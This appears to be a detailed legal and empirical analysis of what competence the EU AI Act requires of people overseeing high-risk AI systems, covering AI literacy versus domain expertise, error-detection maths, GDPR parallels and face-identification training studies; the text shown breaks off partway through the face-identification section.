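# What competence and expertise the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

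## What the AI Act asks of the people who oversee a high-risk system

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices and places few or no duties on most AI systems. Of the systems it permits, those it classes as high-risk face the strictest requirements. One of these is human oversight, which means that people must be able to monitor a high-risk system at work, notice when it goes wrong, and overrule or stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this job to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The Act does not specify whether that competence means knowledge of the field in which the system works, knowledge of AI, or both.

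A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams or rates the credit of loan applicants. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI used as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a surgical robot, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product. Deciding whether a system is high-risk takes some interpretation, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, contain practical examples.

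The duties fall on two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a bank licenses a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. An overseer is a person the bank assigns to oversee that system.

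### The provider designs, the deployer picks the people

Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some measures into the system, such as a display of its confidence level, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second officer reviews every refusal above a certain sum.

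Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Its second paragraph, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job and to give them "the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Beyond these duties, they may organise their own staff as they like. A bank, for example, could appoint underwriters, compliance officers or data scientists, as long as they are competent.

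Under this division, the provider knows where the system fails but has no say in who will oversee it. The deployer, which knows its staff, depends on the provider for an account of the system's weak points. Article 14(4) reflects this division. It lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and places no duty on the overseers themselves. A provider could comply fully and the bank could still appoint someone unable to use what the provider supplied, which Article 26(2) is meant to prevent.

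These requirements do not bind anyone yet. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The amending law cites delays with technical standards and national authorities as the reasons.

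Even then, the rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. New units of an old, unchanged model are also exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. Article 26 is not among the provisions it may limit, so the duty to appoint competent people still applies to those products. Machinery, however, now falls under its own product law, which must reflect the Article 14 requirements by August 2028. The amending law does not require a counterpart to Article 26.

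### Five capacities and three kinds of knowledge

Three kinds of knowledge could make an overseer competent, and people often have one without the others. Domain expertise is demonstrated skill in the task that the system performs or supports, such as reading mammograms or judging whether a household can repay a loan. Years in the job alone do not establish it. Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy, the general skill and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks, and Article 4 sets a separate duty concerning it. System-specific knowledge is knowing what a particular system can do, where it fails and how to read its outputs.

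At the bank, an underwriter may judge loans very well but know nothing about the scoring model. A colleague with good AI literacy knows that models tend to do badly on cases unlike their training data. Only someone with system-specific knowledge knows that this model was trained mostly on data from salaried employees and is therefore weak on self-employed applicants.

The five capacities in Article 14(4) can be sorted by this threefold division, although the Act does not use it. Point (a) covers the ability to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so as to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Most of this is system-specific knowledge, but to notice unexpected performance, an overseer must know what to expect. That expectation can come from the provider's documentation, which might give a normal range for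 the refusal rate, or from domain expertise, as when an underwriter sees a refusal and thinks the applicant should have had the loan.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output frames the options before the person has considered them. People defer most readily when the system performs a difficult calculation or handles specialised data that they feel unqualified to question. If someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated again. Knowing about this bias is a form of AI literacy that a general course can teach. But point (b) only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, and a person can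 be aware of a bias and still have it. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced the bias, and a lecture on automation bias does not provide that exposure.

To interpret the output correctly, which is point (c), the overseer needs knowledge of the specific system, because a score of 0.7 might be a probability of default or a rank among applicants. The overseer also needs domain expertise to understand what the score means for the person concerned. The Act mentions "interpretation tools", but these can mislead, because an overseer can understand an explanation without being able to tell that it is a bad one. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS recounts, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of them with a machine's recommendation and an explanation of it. The clinicians chose significantly less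 accurately when the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to read.

Point (d) covers the decision not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Domain expertise matters most here. To reverse a refusal, the officer needs a reason to believe that this applicant can repay. AI literacy may lead the officer to doubt the system in general, but it does not show which refusals to doubt. The decision also takes authority and some courage, since operators may hesitate for fear that the system will turn out to be right.

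The last ability, in point (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar. This again requires knowledge of the specific system, beyond where the button is. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers must also understand the consequences of their interventions. For example, someone who halts a triage system mid-shift should know how the hospital will sort its patients without it.

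So general AI literacy is the main requirement in only one of the five points. System-specific knowledge is the main requirement in three. Domain expertise is the main requirement in the point on overriding outputs and is also part of two others. Other readers might classify some of the points differently, but a general AI course would probably not cover the whole list on any reading.

Effective oversight also takes more than knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for it. As *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists them, the overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access to what is going on, self-control, and fitting intentions. In Article 26(2), competence and training bear on epistemic access and authority bears on causal power, but nothing corresponds directly to intentions.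 The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees passed them on without proper review.

Deployers may divide the work among people who each have some of the three kinds of knowledge, since Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" in the plural. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement for software that looks for bleeding in head scans, in which a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in the model's performance. But when a wrong output is about to affect a patient, the person present has to see that it is wrong, and a colleague's knowledge helps only if that person thinks to ask.

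### Wrong outputs from a system that seems to work

How much domain expertise an overseer needs depends on what goes wrong. If the loan officer's screen freezes, that is a visible malfunction, which anyone in the room can spot. A substantive error is an output that is wrong on the merits of the case although the system appears to be working normally. For example, the system might refuse a self-employed applicant because of irregular income. The refusal arrives on time, in the usual format, and the reason is plausible, but the applicant's accounts show that the income varies by season and comfortably covers the repayments.

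Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. A frozen screen meets all three by itself, but with the refused loan, the officer must have access to the accounts, open them, and know what seasonal income looks like. If the interface shows only a score, even the bank's best underwriter lacks the information to check it. Domain expertise is therefore necessary for catching many substantive errors, but it may not be enough.

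The EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users miss. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments that were in a number of cases unsafe or incorrect, including chemotherapy unsuited to the patient's condition. Its makers relied on oncologists to catch such errors. The oncologists had the domain expertise, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

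Some substantive errors show up only across many cases. If a scoring system refuses one group of applicants more often than it should, each refusal may look defensible, and an underwriter who reads files one at a time will probably miss the pattern. Finding it requires someone who can analyse aggregate data from weeks of decisions. Gaube and colleagues treat this work as a separate, systemic layer of oversight. Expertise in lending would help the analyst explain the pattern more than find it.

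### Taking advice and monitoring

The overseer's position matters as well as the error. A loan officer who reads the system's recommendation and then decides is taking advice, and no decision is made until the officer acts. An operator who watches a system approve and refuse loans on its own is monitoring, and the decisions take effect unless the operator intervenes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the officer a gate and the operator a switch. A default setting can determine which role a person has. The person is a gate if the computer acts only after approval, and a switch if it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.

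Baum and Laux assign the oversight that Article 14 requires to the role of the switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every case is necessary to the process but may not oversee anything. The Act separates the roles less sharply. Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, and the obvious overseer of such a system is often the person who receives its advice. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but consider it a hazard, because someone who does their own work through the system has less distance from it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

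The overseer and the user can also be different people. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while staff watch the exchange for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. The staff, who take no advice from the chatbot, need the skill to recognise a person at risk and a way to step in.

Most experiments with wrong AI outputs study advised decisions. Participants get a case and a recommendation, and researchers count how often they follow a bad one. Those results should be applied cautiously to monitoring, which is probably harder. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when a system rarely fails in an obvious way, and Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television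 show on a phone. A lack of driving skill does not explain the driver's failure to watch the road. A participant who judges fifty cases in an hour, knowing that researchers will score each answer, is in a different state of mind from someone monitoring a system, so such an experiment is more likely to overestimate how many errors a monitor would catch than to underestimate it. Monitoring is also likely to become more common, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* points out that the human role becomes more supervisory as a system's automation increases.

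### When oversight reduces errors

An overseer has to catch wrong outputs and also leave correct ones alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a signal detection problem, in which someone must tell a signal (here, a wrong output) from background noise. Three quantities describe the situation:

- the system error rate *e*, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
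- the catch rate *c*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer identifies as wrong;
- the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly identifies as wrong.

Consider yes/no decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, and assume that every flag reverses the output and that all errors cost the same. Out of *N* cases the system gets *eN* wrong. The overseer flags *c × eN* of these, and since there are only two possible answers, each reversal puts an error right. The system gets the other *(1 − e)N* cases right. The overseer flags *f × (1 − e)N* of them, and each of those reversals turns a correct decision into a wrong one. Oversight lowers the total number of errors only if it corrects more than it spoils:

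$$c \times e > f \times (1 - e)$$

An invented example shows how demanding this is. A system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Its overseer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions.

| | System wrong (50 cases) | System right (950 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer reverses the output | 30 errors corrected | about 48 correct outputs spoiled |
| Overseer lets it stand | 20 errors remain | about 902 stay correct |

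Oversight raises the number of errors from 50 to about 68, made up of 20 that the overseer missed and about 48 that the overseer introduced. The bank's customers are worse off, even though the overseer catches most of the system's mistakes and accepts 95% of its correct outputs.

Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the overseer reduces total errors only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. With a catch rate of 60%, false alarms would have to stay below about 3.2%. Even an overseer who caught every error would do more harm than good once the false-alarm rate passed about 5.3%. If the system's error rate were 20%, the same overseer would be useful, cutting total errors from 200 to 120 per 1,000 outputs. This matters for interpreting experiments, because researchers often include many wrong outputs to have enough to study. If half the outputs are wrong,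 the catch rate only has to exceed the false-alarm rate (*c > f*). Almost any attentive person can meet that condition, but the same person might fail with a system that errs once in twenty cases.

Both assumptions can be relaxed. If a flag only sends the case to a second reviewer, that reviewer may clear many of the false alarms, which then mostly just take up time. If the task has more than two possible answers, as with an essay mark or a diagnosis, an overseer can spot a wrong output without knowing the right one, and needs enough domain expertise to replace it. Uncorrected errors and spoiled outputs also often do different amounts of damage. In the example, the benefits and harms of oversight are equal if an uncorrected error does about 1.6 times as much damage as a spoiled output. A missed cancer seems to exceed that ratio easily when compared with an unnecessary follow-up scan.

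Catch rates alone, then, say little about an overseer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's work with AI, warns that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion. Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate mixes together, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence a person wants before acting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

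$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The overseer in the example has a *d′* of about 1.9. Suppose that this person becomes no better at telling good refusals from bad but demands much stronger evidence before reversing one. On the standard equal-variance version of the model, with the criterion that minimises total errors, the catch rate drops to about 27% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.6%. Total errors come to about 42, against 50 with no overseer and 68 with the more suspicious one. The overseer who catches fewer than half as many errors is the one worth having.

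Training can change a person's sensitivity or their criterion. A course that only makes people warier of AI would shift the criterion, so *c* and *f* would rise together. Better knowledge of lending, or of where this particular model goes wrong, could raise sensitivity, so that catches increase without a matching rise in false alarms. Both kinds of training would raise the catch rate, so we would need the false-alarm rate to tell which had made the person a better overseer.

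## The competence duty and the AI literacy duty compared

Two duties in the AI Act can lead an organisation to train its staff in AI. Article 26(2), the competence duty, covers the people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 4, the AI literacy duty, covers almost everyone who works with any AI system and has applied since 2 February 2025. When employers have to start appointing competent overseers in December 2027, many may have been running literacy courses for years and may hope that the same courses make their overseers competent. Whether they do depends on what "necessary competence" means, and the Act supports two readings.

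### The two duties side by side

| | AI literacy (Article 4, as amended) | Competence of overseers (Article 26(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Deployers |
| People covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | People whom the deployer assigns to human oversight |
| Systems covered | All AI systems | High-risk AI systems |
| Standard | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Assign only people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
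| Penalty | Set by each member state, with an exception for systems under the AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 (current wording from 27 July 2026) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The most important difference is the standard each duty sets. Article 4 requires a reasonable effort, so an organisation that makes one has complied even if some of its staff learn little. Article 26(2) requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence. On that wording, a deployer is in breach if it appoints an overseer who cannot do the job, even if it trained them conscientiously.

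The two duties also differ in content. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy for providers, deployers and "affected persons", and includes awareness of AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Because the definition also applies to people such as a job applicant rejected by an AI tool, it can hardly describe all the skills an overseer needs. But it takes into account each group's rights and obligations under the Act, so deployers of high-risk systems, who have more obligations than most, may need to know more.

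In practice, literacy courses can be quite general. *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, a note by the law firm Linklaters on EU guidance that predates the amendment, lists the minimum content: what AI is and how it works, whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, and what risks employees should know about, such as a chatbot inventing answers. The note treats training for overseers of high-risk systems as a related but separate requirement, as does Cabral (2025) on the blog EU Law Analysis. Cabral saw the main consequence of Article 4 as training that gives staff a reasonable understanding of the systems their organisation uses and a general knowledge of AI's benefits and dangers.

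The penalties also differ. Article 99(4) lists provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes Article 26 but not Article 4. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for appointing an incompetent overseer is therefore €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps.

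A breach of Article 4 can still lead to penalties. Article 99(1), in the version adopted in July 2026, obliges member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The same amendment lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, fine breaches of any applicable provision up to the Article 99(4) maximum, even if Article 99(4) does not list that provision. The AI Office supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but it can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same undertaking. A model developer that screened its own job applicants with its own tool could therefore face a large fine for neglecting AI literacy, while an unrelated employer that bought the same tool would answer to national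 authorities under national rules.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Until July 2026, Article 4 was stricter. It required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, and the *EU AI Act* page on the article still gives this wording. The new version requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Both versions require organisations to consider their staff's knowledge and training, the context in which staff will use the system, and the people they will use it on.

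Recital 8 of the amending law bases the change on stakeholder reports that a strict duty did not suit every type of provider and deployer, and on data indicating that it created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

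The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, Article 26(2) or the definition of AI literacy. The reasons in recital 8 would not easily apply to Article 26(2), because they concern a duty on every firm with a chatbot, whereas Article 26(2) covers only organisations that use high-risk systems. Still, little can be inferred from the lawmakers' silence, since the same law postponed Article 26(2) by sixteen months and they may have left its content for later. They did add Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Under Article 99(1), member states must take those guidelines into account when they set penalties.

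Under the original Article 4, a deployer could argue that its overseers had the AI literacy they needed because it had ensured a sufficient level for the context. The new wording weakens that argument, because a deployer can now comply without anyone reaching a particular level. A course certificate shows that the deployer supported learning, but not that an overseer is competent, even if competence is entirely a matter of AI literacy.

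### Competence as AI literacy

Under the literacy reading, overseers are competent if they understand AI well enough for the job and have had any training needed for the particular system. Domain expertise is useful, but the law does not require it.

The best evidence for this reading is recital 91. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which help courts interpret its articles but create no duties. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, the competence that overseers need includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", and they should also have the training and authority to do their job. The recital names no other kind of knowledge, though lawmakers could have added knowledge of the field.

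But "in particular" introduces an example and leaves room for others. The recital also ties the required level to the tasks of carrying out the instructions for use and overseeing the system, so "adequate" means adequate for that work. Recital 91 is good evidence against appointing an experienced loan officer who knows nothing about AI, but much weaker evidence that knowing about AI is enough for someone who knows nothing about loans.

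Supporters of the literacy reading can also point out that the Act names no qualification. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should be "competent, properly qualified and trained". *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), written in April 2024 on the provisional text, reports that this proposal was dropped in the final negotiations. One could infer that lawmakers considered and rejected a requirement of professional qualifications, but Griesel and Matschak do not draw that conclusion or give a reason for the change. "Qualified" also suggests a diploma or a licence, and a person can be very good at a task without either. The Act covers uses as different as exam scoring and surgical robots, so no single qualification would have suited them all.

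Other laws fill part of this gap. Article 26(3), as the European Commission quotes it, leaves a deployer's other obligations under EU and national law intact, so a hospital must still obey the rules on who may practise medicine. In-house recruiters generally need no licence, so Article 26(2) may be the only rule on their competence as overseers.

The same paragraph also leaves deployers free to arrange their staff and work as they see fit in order to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Given that purpose, the freedom more naturally covers matters such as which department does the work, how many people share it and when they do it. Someone who favours the literacy reading could argue that it also lets deployers decide what an overseer needs to know, but that goes too far, because Article 26(2) would require nothing if deployers could define competence as they liked.

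### Competence as skill in the task

On the domain reading, an overseer whose job includes judging whether individual outputs are right needs domain expertise as well as AI literacy.

This reading starts from the word "necessary", which makes sense only in relation to some task. Recital 73 of the Act refers to the competence, training and authority that overseers need "to carry out that role". Article 14(5) uses the same terms for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must usually verify it separately. Verifying a face match requires comparing faces, which someone who knows a great deal about AI may still do poorly.

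The argument shows that competence depends on the role, but not that every role needs domain expertise. Shutting down a system that has stopped responding, for example, mostly takes knowledge of the system. The word "necessary" also does not indicate how much expertise is enough.

The domain reading also relies on Article 26(2) listing competence and training separately. If completing a course made someone competent, "competence" would add nothing to "training". This is a fair argument against treating a certificate as proof of competence, but a weaker one about what the competence must cover, because the pair could equally mean general AI knowledge plus training on the system. The separate listing may also matter less because legal drafters often use overlapping words.

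Sterz and colleagues also distinguish training from domain expertise. They don't count competence among their four conditions for effective oversight because they regard it as the knowledge and ability that help a person meet those conditions, though they doubt that anyone without it could oversee a system effectively. Training can contribute to all four conditions. Domain expertise contributes to two, causal power and above all epistemic access, since a physician who is good at diagnosing a disease is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. A deployer could therefore appoint a real expert who is too tired or too poorly motivated to oversee the system effectively. Sterz and colleagues write that overseers "may require" domain expertise, and that an overseer can be ignorant of some things as long as they know enough for their purpose. This fits a standard that varies with the task.

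Article 14(4) gives the domain reading firmer support. Providers must enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly and to override them "in any particular situation". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should be determined in conjunction with Article 14. They also treat effectiveness, which Article 14 requires, as the legal standard for oversight. If they are right, a deployer must consider whether its overseer could use the power to override in practice. Using it on a loan refusal, for example, takes some skill in judging loans.

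One objection is that the domain reading turns Article 14(4) into a list of skills that deployers must look for. The provision binds providers, applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and requires them to make an override possible. On a related point, Laux and Ruschemeier say only that it is "at least possible" and plausible that deployers must make overseers aware of automation bias, so far as deployers control its causes, such as workload and training. But if the two articles are read separately, the provider would oddly have to build an override while the deployer would not have to choose someone able to use it.

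The last argument is that oversight is meant to prevent harm, and someone who cannot recognise a wrong output will prevent little of it. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, gives a reason for caution about this argument. Fink's 2026 commentary on Article 14, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, organises the Act's requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and the environment in which they work. The second is closer to AI literacy and system-specific knowledge than to domain expertise. Fink also thinks that people are not very good at double-checking algorithmic outputs and are better at giving those affected a hearing. If that is true even of experts, a deployer gains less from appointing one than the domain reading assumes. Whether it is true of experts is an empirical question, and the answer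 may vary by field.

The dispute may be partly about what "AI literacy" means. Griesel and Matschak write that it has two dimensions, the competence to understand the subject matter and the ability to assess the system's output critically. If "subject matter" means a field such as lending or medicine, AI literacy already includes domain knowledge and the two readings are nearly the same. But the phrase could equally mean AI itself, and Article 3(56) does not mention the field in which a system works. Including domain knowledge in the definition would also have a strange result, because Article 4 would then require every employer to support its staff's knowledge of their own professions.

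The Act's text fits best with a requirement that depends on the overseer's role. Every overseer needs some AI literacy and some knowledge of the system. Those who must decide whether individual outputs are right also need domain expertise, but those who only watch for malfunctions may not. This is an interpretation, and the courts have not had a chance to confirm it because the competence duty does not apply yet.

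### What the text leaves open

Even on the domain reading, the Act does not set a level of competence. An overseer might have to be as good at the task as the average professional, better than the system, or merely good enough to notice gross errors. These standards differ greatly, particularly for a system that outperforms most professionals. The Act also does not specify what counts as evidence of competence, so a deployer could rely on a degree, years of service, a course certificate or a test. An overseer's competence can go out of date when the provider updates the model, but Article 26(2) does not mention reassessment.

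Griesel and Matschak add practical questions, such as how many qualified people a deployer needs and whether it may assign oversight to third parties. They find it "more than questionable" whether such flexibility is appropriate for high-risk systems. They also see a weakness in the Act's requirement that providers give due consideration to the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer. They argue that providers can meet this requirement easily because they have no duty to investigate.

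Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to adopt rules that better protect workers when employers use AI. A country could, for example, require the person overseeing a system that allocates shifts or assesses performance to know the work involved. The provision appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

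An overseer's incompetence is also hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss how an authority could show that automation bias had affected an overseer, and much of their discussion applies to incompetence too. A single bad decision is rarely enough evidence, since competent people make mistakes. Re-running the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer had been told about automation bias and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Some tasks also have no agreed right answer against which to measure the overseer.

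### The test in data protection law

A similar question arose earlier in EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so regulators had to decide what kind of involvement counts. The guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board, were revised in 2018. They require the oversight to be meaningful and the person to have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and to consider all the relevant data.

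The guidelines' test resembles Article 26(2) in pairing competence with authority, but it ties competence to the decision, whereas recital 91 refers to tasks of oversight and mentions AI literacy. A person has to be able to judge a loan to change its refusal for good reasons. The comparison therefore supports the domain reading, but only modestly, because the guidelines do not bind courts or define competence. They also help to determine whether a decision counts as automated, whereas Article 26(2) determines whom a deployer may appoint.

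Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They draw on the SCHUFA case of 2023, which concerned a German credit agency's scores and in which the EU's Court of Justice considered the whole process of granting a loan. On their reading, a decision counts as automated if the score was decisive for it, even if the person responsible had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. For example, a bank could appoint an excellent underwriter with full authority who in practice follows the score every time. The underwriter's competence would help the bank under the AI Act but might not help it at all under Article 22 of the GDPR.

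### An HR officer with a general AI course

Suppose a manufacturer uses a high-risk recruitment tool to rank 200 applicants for a maintenance engineer job and propose 20 for interview. An HR officer can add or remove names before approving the list. The officer has worked in recruitment for six years and has completed the company's general AI course, which covers how AI works, what a deployer is and what can go wrong. The tool has ranked a former ship's engineer 140th because the application contains few of the job titles common in factories. This is a substantive error, since the applicant has spent ten years doing very similar work at sea.

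The company has probably met its Article 4 duty towards this officer. Under the amended text, it does not matter how much the officer remembers.

On the literacy reading of Article 26(2), the company probably falls just short of compliance. The course did not explain what the tool's ranks mean or that the tool depends heavily on job titles, and an officer who does not know this can hardly interpret the output correctly. Handing over the manual may not solve the problem. Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, a law firm's summary from before the amendment, reports the Commission's view that just asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may in many cases be ineffective and insufficient. After a proper session on the tool, the officer would count as competent on this reading and would know to look again at applicants with unusual job titles, which might be enough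 to draw their attention to the ship's engineer's application.

The officer would then have to decide whether this person can maintain factory machinery. On the domain reading, the ability to judge this is part of the necessary competence, and six years in recruitment do not establish it. The officer may be good at interviewing and know employment law well, yet have no idea what a ship's engineer does. The company could ask the maintenance manager to review the list with the officer. The example also shows a difficulty with the domain reading, because the company first has to decide whether the relevant domain is recruitment, engineering or both.

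Overseers may also need to know discrimination law, as an example from Laux and Ruschemeier shows. A provider states that its recruitment tool is fair if the selection rate for each minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the ratio means little with so few applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer is not bound by the provider's threshold and should instead consider EU non-discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. A general AI course would teach the overseer that tools can be biased, but to decide whether this shortlist is discriminatory, the overseer needs to know the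 law and look at both the selected and the rejected applicants.

Neither reading deals with the officer's incentives. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also oversee the system for unfairness. These two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite more people who look less suitable. More training in AI or engineering would not remove that conflict, but a separate reviewer might.

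If the ship's engineer complained, an investigator would look for different evidence under each reading. Under the literacy reading, the company could produce the course certificate and a record of the session on the tool. Under the domain reading, it would also have to show that someone with a say in the shortlist could assess a maintenance engineer. The time stamps could count against the company under either reading. If the officer approved the list 90 seconds after opening it, nobody had seriously considered the 180 people it left out, and the company might also have to explain under the GDPR why this was not an automated decision.

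## Face identification: short training, long experience and tested skill

The Act specifies what the competent person has to do in face identification. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. For example, if software links a face in CCTV footage to a name in a database, both people must compare the faces and agree. A wrong name is a substantive error, and it is hard to spot if the two faces look alike.

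According to the European Commission's page, the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The police must therefore carry out the check unless a law exempts them. Under a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the two people may belong to the same organisation or to different ones, one of them may be the person operating the system, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay.

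Much of the evidence comes from passport offices, whose work lies largely outside this rule. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes one-to-one verification, so Article 14(5) does not cover an officer who compares a traveller with a passport photo. Both jobs nevertheless require the same skill of deciding whether two images of a stranger show one person. People match familiar faces very well but typically get 20–30% of pairs wrong when the faces are unfamiliar.

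### Courses in comparing faces

Many agencies train staff with a short course and treat attendance as evidence of competence. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of eleven such courses. Government agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the USA, including police forces and passport offices, ran nine, and a private biometrics company ran two. Most lasted a day or less. All taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces part by part, and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half told trainees that the task is difficult. Two gave error rates, and only one cited research to support anything it taught.

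The researchers then tested four of the courses on 236 practitioners and 152 novices, including the control groups. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, took a course, and then judged new pairs. The control groups took a course on something else, such as workplace safety, or a face identification course that earlier tests had shown to be useless. This let the researchers separate the effect of the training from the effect of practising on the test.

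Two of the courses were online and took an hour. Sixty students took one or the other, and their accuracy did not improve on any of three tests. The results were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the courses did nothing than if they worked. An experienced instructor taught the third course in person over half a day. The trainees were 204 employees of an Australian government agency who had compared faces in their jobs for seven years on average. They did not improve either, and neither did those among them who had never taken such a course.

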